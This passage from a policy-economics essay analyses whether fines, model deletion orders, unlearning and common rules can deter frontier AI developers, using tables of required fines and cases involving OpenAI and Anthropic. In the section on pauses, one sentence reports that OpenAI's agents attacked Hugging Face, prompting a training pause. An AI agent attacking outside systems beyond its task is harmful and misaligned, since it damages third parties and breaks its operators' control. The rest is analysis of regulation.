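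The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is still in committee, goes further. Tom's Guide reports that a company could forfeit assets, including intellectual property associated with a violation, and that a new federal department could have dangerous systems made inoperative. Unlike deletion, forfeiture would give the asset to the government, which could sell or use it. Selling or using a superintelligent system would defeat the purpose of the ban, so the power to make such systems inoperative matters more. For patents or ordinary software, forfeiture avoids destroying something useful.

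### What remains after deletion

*The Law of Stop* argues that deletion is especially promising for AI because the danger lies in a model's parameters and the versions derived from them, rather than in anything a person does. This is a good argument about the danger, but the developer's gain is spread beyond the model and its derived versions.

Much of what a developer learns by building a model stays with its staff after the model is deleted. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion on experiments and $1 billion on a final training run that exceeds a compute limit. If a regulator makes it delete the model, its engineers still know which methods worked and can skip the failed experiments. If algorithms keep improving at the historical rate, a run with the same result would need about a third of the computing power a year later, and might then be lawful. The developer would lose some time and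 the $1 billion spent on the final run, but keep the results of its experiments. A court could forbid the company to use specific trade secrets, but it can't make people forget what they learned.

The model may also have passed on its abilities before it was deleted. A developer can use one model's answers to train the next, and rivals can do the same through distillation. *Position* (2026) warns that the advantage from unlawful data persists in later versions built by the same training process. The FTC's wording, "in whole or in part", could reach the developer's own later models, but after two or three generations it might cover everything the company sells, and a judge would hesitate to order that. An order against the developer would not reach a model that a foreign rival trained on the deleted model's answers.

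Deleting a model also means deleting its copies. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. Cloud companies and large customers may hold their own copies, and an order can direct the developer to have them deleted, as the order against Rite Aid did with suppliers. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, deleting every copy is impossible in practice. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) notes that nobody yet knows how the FTC would treat a company that had openly released a model it was later ordered to delete.

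Deletion also leaves the company its past revenue and its customers, and those who built their products around the model may stay for its successor. The later the order comes, the more revenue the company keeps. If a model earns its income evenly over 24 months and the order comes after 18, deletion removes only a quarter of that income. With p at 0.25 and no other gain, the extra fine must then exceed 3.75 times the gain instead of three times. A regulator that took 45 months, the average for a European prohibition decision, would probably be ordering the deletion of a model the company had already retired.

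Finally, a regulator can check that a service has stopped, but it can hardly prove that a company has deleted every copy of a model. The FTC's orders rely on sworn statements, and the Cambridge Analytica case shows that a certificate of deletion can be weak evidence. In response to press reports in 2015, Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete the data. Phillips records that the app's developer and Cambridge Analytica's affiliate certified that they had done so, yet other people or companies still held the data or models based on it.

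Secretly keeping a copy of a model that was ordered deleted is a separate violation. If the copy is worth $1 billion to the company and the chance of discovery is 5 percent, the penalty for falsely certifying deletion must exceed $20 billion to deter it. The threat of prison for perjury is probably a stronger deterrent, because it falls on the person who signs the certificate.

### Unlearning instead of deletion

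Researchers have looked for ways to remove the effects of particular training data without destroying the whole model, a process called machine unlearning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists it, along with direct model editing, as a possible remedy where nobody dealt with the problem before training.

*AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) distinguishes structural methods, which build the possibility of removal into the training process, from empirical ones, which rely on tests. In one structural method, the developer divides the data among several smaller models and averages their answers. If a court orders the removal of some data, the developer drops the model that learned from it. With 20 equal parts, this removes 5 percent of the training data instead of all of it, and the regulator can see exactly what was removed. However, the developer must choose this design before it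 has broken any rule, and frontier developers have little reason to do so because a group of small models usually performs worse than one large model trained on all the data.

Other methods adjust a finished model until it behaves as though it had never seen the data. A regulator can test its behaviour, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and stopping that information from appearing in its answers, two goals that policymakers often confuse. A model may stop reproducing a book and still write better prose because it learned from that book, so the developer keeps the gain that matters for deterrence. Researchers have also found that a little further training can often restore abilities that a model seemed to have lost.

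Whether unlearning can replace deletion depends on what the developer did wrong. If it unlawfully trained on a limited set of personal data, unlearning may give the victims most of what they want. If it skipped a safety test, there is no data to remove, and the sensible remedy is to suspend the model and run the test. If it exceeded a compute limit, the extra computation improved the whole model, so there is no particular unlawful part to remove. A regulator could instead make the developer go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, from just before the run crossed the limit. Developers routinely save checkpoints in case a run fails. Going back to one would remove the effect of the extra computation more exactly than any form of unlearning, although the staff would still know how the longer run turned out.

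### Objections to deletion

One objection to deletion is that it destroys a model that may have cost billions and may be helping researchers or patients, whereas a fine moves money from a company to the state. Supporters can answer that a credible threat of deletion rarely has to be carried out.

The threat to delete a model is hard to make credible, because the more useful a model is, the less willing a regulator or judge will be to destroy it, and developers know this. If developers think there is only a one in ten chance that a court would order deletion after finding a violation, the expected penalty is a tenth of what it would be if deletion were certain. The threat is more credible for models that nobody uses yet, which is a reason to inspect training runs before release.

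Deletion also harms users who did nothing wrong. A hospital or small business may have built its systems around the model, and New York's power to shut down chatbots could affect people who depend on one for companionship. Courts can reduce this harm by allowing a transition period, such as Everalbum's 90 days, and making the company give up its income from the model in the meantime. Users of a general-purpose model can often switch to a competitor's. Shutting a model down quickly is justified when the model is dangerous, because delay puts other people at risk.

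The hardest objection is that deletion can be disproportionate. An order covering any model developed "in part" from unlawful data would treat a developer that misused one document like one that misused a million. Because the penalty is flat, a company that had already used some unlawful data would also have no reason to stop. A legislature could reserve deletion for cases where the violation made a substantial difference to the model or where the model is itself unlawful, and use fines, licence payments or suspension for the rest. But this would give up the deterrence in the earlier example, where the threat of losing a $10 billion model outweighed a $100 million saving even when p was only 0.05.

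## Developers who act for a mission rather than for profit

Fines and deletion orders work by making a violation less profitable. But the leaders of some frontier developers say they are building advanced AI for reasons other than profit, often because somebody less careful would otherwise build it first. A leader who believes this may feel a duty to break a rule even if the company is fined for it.

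### Adding the mission to the gain

So far G has counted only the company's own money. A mission-motivated developer also cares about whether AI causes a catastrophe, and about whose AI it is. Suppose its leaders think that a catastrophe is more likely by d if a rival wins the race than if they do. Skipping a safety test raises their own chance of winning, w, by Δw, but it also makes their model more dangerous by k. If V is the amount of the company's money the leaders would give up to avoid a certain catastrophe, the violation has a mission value of

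M = V × (Δw × d − (w + Δw) × k).

The first product inside the brackets is the danger avoided by beating the rival, and the second is the danger added by skipping the test. The developer violates when G + M exceeds the expected penalty.

The table assumes three evenly matched labs, one of which gains a two-month lead. By Gan's formula, the lead adds 3.4 percentage points to that lab's chance of winning. Skipping the test adds one percentage point to the risk from its model. The lab's leaders would spend $1 billion to cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, so V is $1 trillion. The financial gain is $7 billion, the lowest earlier estimate, and p is 0.25.

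| Added chance of catastrophe if a rival wins (d) | Mission value (M) | G + M | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | −$2.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $20 billion |
| 11 points | about zero | $7 billion | $28 billion |
| 20 points | $3.1 billion | $10.1 billion | $41 billion |
| 50 points | $13.3 billion | $20.3 billion | $81 billion |

The same concern for humanity can lead a developer to hold back or to press ahead, depending on its opinion of its rivals. Stronger conviction widens the gap between the fines needed in the two cases. If V were $10 trillion, the developer in the first row would run the test without any threat of a fine, and the one in the last row would need a fine of about $560 billion to do so.

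Leaders have to estimate d and k themselves, and they are poorly placed to do it. A chief executive who feels sure that the test would find nothing sets k at zero, and then any distrust of a rival is enough to favour skipping the test.

### What founders and leaders have said

Sam Altman proposed the project that became OpenAI in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. Altman doubted that anyone could stop the development of AI, and thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI started that December as a non-profit. Its 2018 charter said that its primary duty was to humanity, and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, describes its work as a "calculated bet" that safety-focused developers should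 be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming anyway. In the formula's terms, the founders of both companies thought d was large, and Anthropic's founders thought so after working at OpenAI.

Anthropic's mission is part of its legal structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. On most other matters the seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes through a single share that carries no right to profits.

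This structure allows the leaders to put the mission ahead of profit but does little to make them do so. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think it gives the company wide leeway in deciding whether it is benefiting society, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance between profit and public benefit. The prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), but also warns that the company may not achieve it. The founders' pledge to donate 80 percent of their wealth is better evidence that money is not their main aim, though a completed donation would be stronger.

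Leaders' remarks about spending suggest that an ordinary fine would not deter them. In 2024 Altman told students at Stanford that he didn't care whether OpenAI burned $500 million or $50 billion a year, so long as it could pay its bills on the way to AGI. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be unfortunate, but that Meta ran a greater risk by being too slow. According to the investor Gavin Baker, Google's co-founder Larry Page used to say inside the company that he would rather go bankrupt than lose the race, though this remark is second-hand. The leaders of a company that cares only about profit could say all of this if they thought the prize was large enough, so these statements are weak evidence of a mission but good evidence that G + M is large.

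### The change to Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, is the clearest case of a developer giving up a restraint because of its rivals. In the first version, from 2023, the company promised not to train or release models above certain capability levels until it had adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

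In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger level, so they made a weak case for industry-wide action. Governments had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. A later edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that if a careful developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

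The policy still commits Anthropic to delay its most capable models in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and this commitment ends if Anthropic loses its lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case it must at least match their precautions. These are the two situations in which the formula gives a negative mission value, because Δw is close to zero when a developer is far ahead and gains little from going faster, and d is close to zero when its rivals are careful.

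A critic could say that a company's promise to pause only when it would lose little by pausing is worth very little. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not loosen its existing safeguards, although GovAI's first reaction to the revision was rather negative. In April Anthropic added that it might pause in other situations too.

Anthropic rewrote its own rule in public, which it could not do with a statute, so the episode does not show that it would break a law. It justified the change by arguing that the rule did not bind its competitors. It also says that it would probably be best for outside bodies to judge the safety of every relevant developer. A developer that reasons this way should be easier to deter when a rule covers all its serious rivals, and harder when some of them, such as Chinese companies, are beyond the regulator's reach.

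### Pauses and calls to slow down

Both OpenAI and Anthropic held back work in 2026 without an order from any government. Axios and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and suspended more in September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI stopped the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, after its researchers raised safety concerns. These pauses came after embarrassing incidents, when regulators and lawyers were already watching, so a company that cared only about profit might have done the same.

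In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that safety work could keep up. His essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter with the same aim. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own, which gives up little or none of its lead. Altman endorsed the call and said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

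Sceptics saw a commercial motive in the essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares, and argued against trusting the industry to regulate itself. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, listed readings of the essay that ranged from marketing before the share sale to a proposal far too weak for the danger. Mowshowitz (2026) went through the prospectus in October in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that Anthropic would not slow down by itself.

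A month later, Anthropic slowed down slightly. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, it announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained one for AI research. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

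A six-week delay would lower Anthropic's chance of winning by about 2.2 percentage points under Gan's formula if its rivals do not also slow down. With the smallest prize considered earlier, $0.2 trillion, that loss is worth about $4.5 billion, more than twice the maximum European fine for a company with $70 billion in sales. Delaying releases would also cost Anthropic revenue, because more than 80 percent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

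The true sacrifice may be smaller, since better security protects the company's own secrets and a safer model may sell better. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on the news. If investors reward restraint, a pause doesn't show whether a company is pursuing a mission or a high share price.

The restraint also has a limit, since the record so far fits a developer that will pay billions for safety but will not willingly fall behind. Mathur reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. A six-week delay is shorter than both gaps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", though he says Anthropic would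 stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He also says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

### Offenders moved by conviction

An offender may care more about a cause than about any penalty the law can impose. Economists and criminologists have studied this mostly in political crime, which is far more violent than anything an AI company is likely to do but raises the same problem for deterrence.

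William Landes found that American aircraft hijackings between 1961 and 1976 fell when hijackers became more likely to be caught and faced longer sentences. Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero later studied 1,101 attempted hijackings around the world from 1931 to 2003. They found that measures such as metal detectors and tighter laws reduced hijackings by people without a political cause but had no significant effect on those by terrorists.

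Penalties can deter people who act from conviction. In 1994 the US Congress made blocking the entrance of an abortion clinic a federal crime, punishable by fines and prison. The National Abortion Federation counted 66 blockades in 1993 and five in 1995, although more violent attacks on clinics continued. Many blockaders had jobs and families to lose, and they could still protest lawfully. The law seems to have deterred the moderately committed majority better than the few extremists. A frontier developer needs thousands of employees, and most of them are probably closer to that majority than to the extremists.

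Where penalties do not deter, economists recommend removing the ability to offend. In a 1987 article on incapacitation, Shavell showed that the decision to do so should depend on the harm the offender would otherwise do and the cost of preventing it. It should not depend on the chance of catching the offender, which multiplies every fine calculated so far. But preventing one kind of offence can lead to another. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but that terrorists took more hostages in other ways. A developer that loses access to large data centres might similarly put more effort into better algorithms.

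### Cutting off the means

Fines can deter a mission-motivated developer because it still needs money for chips and salaries. Even leaders who care only about winning can measure a fine by how much it would delay them. If a violation gains two months and the probability of a fine is 0.25, the fine must set the company back by more than eight months for the expected delay to exceed the gain.

Algorithms have historically improved by a factor of three a year. At that rate, a developer with half as much computing power for its next model would fall roughly seven and a half months behind. To achieve this, the fine would therefore have to force the developer to cut its computing power by slightly more than half.

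None of the fines in force could do that to Anthropic. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz attributes this to an accounting change in the value of notes that investors held, and counts $131 billion of cash on hand before the share sale. The sale raised a record $81 billion, according to KTVU, though part of that went to existing shareholders. Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, so a European fine of $2.1 billion would equal less than three weeks of payments. The $28 billion fine in the second row of the table would equal nine months of payments, but the company could pay it with about a fifth of the $131 billion.

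Anthropic is more vulnerable than one would guess from its cash, because it has large fixed commitments. Yeni Şafak reports that since late 2025 Anthropic has promised at least $417 billion for chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026, and must pay it regardless of how its business does. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. A large fine would take money the company has already promised to suppliers. An order to stop selling a model would be worse, because the company would lose the income and still owe the suppliers.

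Anthropic will then need investors again. Outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but they can decline to buy more shares. They might instead replace the money if they think the violation has improved the company's chance of winning. An investor who expects a $28 billion fine and a $340 billion gain has no reason to leave. Investors will cut off a developer only if they fear repeated penalties or the loss of its business.

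Employees may react sooner. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. A public violation would undermine that appeal, and the people most likely to leave would be those who believed in the mission. Staff can also side with a leader against the rules. When OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The board had the legal power to put the mission first, but could not do so without the support of staff and investors.

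Computing power is the hardest input for a developer to replace. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply its chips and servers, and resell its models. They have far more to lose from breaking the law than a developer whose leaders think they are saving the world, so a penalty for knowingly supplying a developer that breaks the law could work through companies with ordinary commercial motives.

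### When a fine becomes a price

A fine can also weaken the sense of obligation that keeps a company within the rules. The best-known evidence is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini counted parents who came late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began charging parents 10 shekels (about $3) for being at least ten minutes late, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. Late arrivals at those six centres roughly doubled over the following weeks, with no such rise at the other four. When the six centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, parents were still late just as often.

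Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and stopped feeling guilty once they could pay for it. Or they may not have known what the centre would do to a parent who was often late, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was mild. The experiment can't separate the two, because nobody measured what the parents thought.

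The study is also small, covering ten day-care centres in one city and testing only one fine, which was less than a babysitter's hourly wage. In another experiment, the same two economists paid students for correct answers in a test. Students who received a tiny sum per answer did worse than those who received nothing, but students who received ten times as much did better than both groups. A fine of 200 shekels might well have made parents collect their children on time. Small charges also do not always backfire. When Ireland put a tax of 15 euro cents on plastic bags in 2002, after a publicity campaign about litter, shoppers cut their use by about 90 percent.

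A company probably can't feel guilty, but its managers can, and they make the decisions. Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick asked people to play the managers of factories that had agreed to limit their pollution. Participants kept the agreement less often under a weak threat of fines than under no threat, apparently because the threat led them to treat the choice as a business decision instead of an ethical one. A stronger threat restored compliance. In Norway, Tor Helge Holmås and colleagues found that patients stayed longer in hospital when local authorities faced fines for being slow to find them a place in long-term care. Local authorities aren't companies, but the finding suggests that organisations can respond to fines as the parents did.

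Some scholars have argued that companies should treat fines as prices. In 1982 Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel wrote that managers "not only may but also should violate the rules when it is profitable". Delaware's courts disagree. A director who knowingly makes a company break the law breaches a duty to the company, even if it profits. In 1984 Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which people pay to do something permitted, from a sanction, which is imposed on them for doing something forbidden.

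For a company like OpenAI, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is as minor as the day-care charge was for parents. The effect would be worst at a developer whose staff now run tests because they think they ought to. The fine for skipping a test would be less than many of the tests cost, and a leader who already thought speed was a duty could pay it with a clear conscience. The second explanation of the day-care result applies even to a developer that doesn't test out of duty. Such a developer may be more cautious when it is unsure how a government would react to a skipped test than after it has seen the government settle for $1 million.

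## Whether a feasible fine can outweigh the prize

A developer that treats a fine as a price will still comply if the fine is high enough. Whether a legislature can set it high enough depends on the violation. The three invented examples below apply the full condition, p × min(S, A) ÷ (1 + r)^t > G, to gains ranging from a small saving to a share of the whole prize. They assume that the developer wants only profit, that the regulator never fines a compliant developer, and that a developer it catches pays the legal maximum.

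### An audit, an early release and a lead

A developer skips an outside audit that it promised in its safety framework. This saves $5 million in fees and staff time but does not speed up the model's release. The chance of a penalty, p, is 0.3, close to the estimated detection rate for corporate fraud.

Another developer skips tests and releases a model two months early. The model brings in $1 billion a month more than the old one, and a successor will replace it on a fixed date, so the gain is $2 billion. The early release has no effect on the AI race, and p is again 0.3.

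Suppose a developer hides a training run that puts it about 18 days ahead, which by Gan's formula raises its chance of winning the race by one percentage point. If the prize is $10 trillion, the highest of the earlier estimates, the expected gain is $100 billion. A hidden run is harder to find than a missing audit, so p is 0.2.

| | Skipped audit | Early release | One-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
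| Gain (G) | $5 million | $2 billion | $100 billion |
| Chance of a penalty (p) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Fine needed, paid at once | $17 million | $6.7 billion | $500 billion |
| Fine needed, paid after 3 years, discounted at 10% | $22 million | $8.9 billion | $666 billion |
| Fine needed, paid after 7 years, discounted at 20% | $60 million | $24 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| European cap for a company with $70 billion in sales | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
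| California's cap for one violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

The European cap is more than 120 times the $17 million fine needed to deter a developer from skipping the audit, and it would still be large enough after a seven-year delay. A Californian court would have to find 17 separate violations to reach $17 million. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would require annual outside audits. The bill's daily fine of up to $1 million could reach $17 million on the seventeenth day.

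For the early release, the maximum European fine has an expected value of $630 million, less than a third of the gain. A fine capped at 3 percent of sales can reach the $6.7 billion needed to match the gain only if the company's sales are at least about $220 billion. Google's parent has sales above that level. Its maximum fine of about $12 billion has an expected value of $3.6 billion, enough to deter it if it would have to pay within a few years.

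Anthropic's cap is much lower. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives the company's 2025 revenue as $4.585 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million if the Commission uses revenue from the year before its decision. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's, the cap rises to about $1.5 billion on 1 January 2027, which is still too little to deter the early release.

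No penalty now in force comes near the $500 billion needed for the one-point lead. The required fine is even larger if the developer expects the race to end soon. With a 20 percent chance each year that the race ends, a 20 percent discount rate and a seven-year wait before the fine is paid, the fine would have to be about $4.3 trillion, even after discounting the prize for its own delay.

### What the developer could pay

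Ability to pay matters only for the one-point lead, at least at the richest companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that major AI developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense, and Anthropic's accounts are consistent with that. The company expected roughly $79.4 billion from its share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Together with its cash at the end of June 2026, that comes to about $211 billion. If it has spent none of that, it could pay the fine for the early release thirty times over.

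Even so, a court that took the whole $211 billion would not deter a developer from pursuing the one-point lead. If the probability of the penalty is 0.2, the expected loss is $42 billion, against a gain of $100 billion. The probability would have to be 0.47 for the developer to break even.

A company can pay a larger fine in shares than in cash. The market valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion after its first day of trading, so an equity fine of 24 percent of the company would cancel the gain. The sale price set the day before implied a value of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), and at that value the fine would have to be 31 percent. No legislature has authorised a fine of this kind, and a start-up with a few billion dollars could not pay it in any form.

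### The assumption that moves the answer most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the fine needed for deterrence. The developer pays at once in every row except the one about delay.

| What changes | Skipped audit | Early release | One-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $17 million | $6.7 billion | $500 billion |
| p rises to 0.9 | $5.6 million | $2.2 billion | $111 billion |
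| p falls to 0.05 | $100 million | $40 billion | $2 trillion |
| Payment after 7 years, discounted at 20% | $60 million | $24 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| A different estimate of the gain | $2.8 billion | $0.7 billion | $10 billion |

The estimate of the gain makes the biggest difference in every column. If the early release only starts a full year of sales two months sooner, it is worth about $0.2 billion instead of $2 billion, and the European cap deters it. For the one-point lead, the lower figure assumes that the winner keeps 1 percent of AI's economic value for one year, which makes the prize $0.2 trillion and the gain $2 billion, the same as for the early release in the original example. A regulator that wants to know whether fines can work should therefore spend more effort on estimating G than on refining p, although detection is the part it can improve.

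The skipped audit gives the most reassuring result. Suppose p is only 0.05, payment takes seven years, the discount rate is 20 percent and the developer sees a 20 percent yearly chance that the race will end. The fine needed is $1.7 billion, which is below the European cap. Most duties now in force, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident, probably cost a developer no more than the audit does. If so, fines suffice for most current duties, provided that the cap is closer to Europe's than to California's. California's maximum of $100 million would be enough for either a p of 0.05 or a seven-year delay, but not both.

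The exception is an audit that would have exposed a more serious breach. Suppose the developer has also exceeded a compute limit, which carries a fine of $2.1 billion, and the audit would raise the chance of a penalty for that breach from 0.1 to 0.5. Skipping the audit then saves an expected $840 million on top of the $5 million, so the fine for skipping it must be $2.8 billion. The regulator can avoid needing so large a fine by ordering a late audit, as long as the records still exist. Rules about keeping records may therefore need heavier penalties than the cost of keeping them would suggest.

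### The regulator's dilemma

A legislature could try to deter the early release with a much larger fine, but that would also make the rules less attractive to a developer that can choose whether to come under them. In The AI regulator's dilemma, a simple model from August 2026, a developer can join a scheme and comply, join and secretly cheat, or stay outside.

Let V be the value of membership, such as access to a market, and C the cost of complying. G is the gain from cheating, which here consists of the compliance cost saved plus any further advantage, minus the cost of hiding the violation. S covers the loss of a licence as well as money. As before, p is the chance that a cheat pays S, and q is the chance that a compliant developer pays it by mistake. Staying outside is worth zero, complying is worth V − C − qS, and cheating is worth V − C + G − pS. Two conditions follow:

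S > G/(p − q), or members cheat, and

S < (V − C)/q, or honest developers stay out.

In the model's example, V is 0.48, C is 0.20, the further advantage is 0.35 and the cost of hiding is 0.10, so G is 0.45, all in units such as billions of euros. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.06, the fine must lie between 1.02 and 4.67. At a fine of 1.46, a developer prefers complying to cheating by the same margin, 0.19, as it prefers joining to staying out.

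Raising that fine by half increases the margin over cheating to 0.51 but reduces the margin over staying out to 0.15. Raising p by half increases the margin over cheating slightly more, to 0.56, and leaves honest members no worse off. Halving q raises both margins to 0.24. Halving either the fine or p makes cheating profitable.

The value of membership also depends on who else has joined. The model sets this value, V, at 0.8 times the share of frontier AI capacity that is inside the scheme and credibly verified. That share is 0.6 in the example. If it falls below 0.36, an honest developer stays out.

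Combining the two conditions shows that no fine can satisfy both unless

V − C > G × q/(p − q).

For the skipped audit, with p at 0.3 and q at 0.06, membership has to be worth only $1.25 million more than it costs. For the one-point lead, with p at 0.2, it has to be worth $43 billion more. If p rose to 0.9, the figure would fall to about $7 billion. Better detection therefore allows a fine that might otherwise be impossible to set.

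The model covers only one developer making one decision on expected values, and its numbers are illustrative. With other starting values, a different condition could fail first. The model also holds G fixed as more developers join, although rivals' compliance changes the value of a violation. The second condition matters mostly for international schemes, voluntary contracts and companies that can leave, because a domestic law applies to a company whether or not it wants to join. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes oversight by contract, concedes that a laboratory that would lose years of work by stopping could withdraw, restructure or move the work to a jurisdiction beyond the contract's reach.

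### The harm that heavy sanctions do

Very heavy sanctions have drawbacks besides the risk of departure. At the 1 percent rate of wrongful fines assumed earlier, a $500 billion fine costs each compliant developer an expected $5 billion, more than twice the gain from the early release. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that heavy compliance costs can entrench the largest laboratories, because only they can afford to comply. If stricter rules apply only above a capability milestone, laboratories may also race to cross it sooner or conceal their progress. The paper's remedies include gradual, predictable steps, strong audit powers and penalties for misreporting.

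Heavy penalties on individuals have a similar drawback. *Who Can Say No?* observes that people with too much personal exposure make the decision that is easiest to defend, which may not be the safest one.

These objections apply much more strongly to fines in the hundreds of billions than to fines on the scale Europe allows. At the same 1 percent error rate, a $2.1 billion fine costs a compliant developer an expected $21 million, about what it might spend on a few audits. Critics of very large fines also need to propose an alternative for the highest-stakes cases, because a $2.1 billion fine is too small to deter a developer from pursuing the one-point lead.

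### Binding every rival

Supporters of a common rule argue that it would shrink the gain from cutting corners. They say developers cut corners mainly because they expect rivals to do so, and that an ordinary fine would be enough to deter them once every rival was bound.

Gan's calculations support the first half of this argument, but how much of the danger they attribute to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. As described earlier, a common rule on speed cuts the racing labs' chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 6 percent. If arriving first no longer improved a lab's chance of the prize, and each lab still chose its own speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent. On this order, the contest explains 91 percent of the difference between racing and a common rule. If each lab first had to count all the risk that its own research creates, the chance would fall to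 33 percent with the contest still running, and the contest would explain only about 39 percent of the difference.

The common rule would also have to cover how fast labs develop capabilities. Gan tests a rule that makes every lab raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent. The labs respond by raising the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent.

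The second half of the argument, that ordinary fines would then suffice, is weaker. Suppose the hidden run behind the one-point lead adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the developer's own stake, an expected loss of about $70 billion. In the RAND model, a developer takes such a loss into account only if its rivals are careful. Its gain then falls from $100 billion to $30 billion, and the fine needed at a p of 0.2 falls from $500 billion to $150 billion, still about 70 times the European cap.

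At that p, a $2.1 billion fine cancels a gain of $420 million. With a $10 trillion prize, a developer gains that much from a lead of less than two hours. With a $0.2 trillion prize, it needs a lead of nearly four days. A common rule therefore lets ordinary fines deter developers who would break it only to keep up, but a developer that sees a chance to get ahead of compliant rivals may find cheating as attractive as before.

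### When to prevent instead of punish

Becker's theory assumes that the state waits for the violation. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, Shavell (2003) asks when the state should step in earlier. It can prevent an act, as when it refuses permission to operate a nuclear plant. It can punish the act whether or not harm follows, as when it fines a hotel that has no sprinklers. Or it can wait for harm and make the responsible party pay.

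Shavell's case for prevention rests on the two quantities in Becker's condition, the likelihood of a sanction and its feasible size. When both are low, threats don't work. If people who pollute a reservoir are hard to catch, the state does better to fence it off. An injunction may likewise be the best way to control a firm that could do great harm but owns little. Both quantities are low for the one-point lead. The likelihood of a penalty is 0.2, and the largest fine now possible is less than half of one percent of what deterrence requires.

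Information also complicates the choice. The less the state knows about the danger of an act compared with the people doing it, the more attractive it is to wait for evidence, and developers know much more about their models than any regulator does. Shavell notes that safety rules mostly cover things an inspector can judge with confidence, such as whether a hotel has sprinklers, and usually leave out details such as how much wood it keeps in the basement. Similarly, a regulator can judge the amount of computing power in a training run more confidently than the quality of a safety test.

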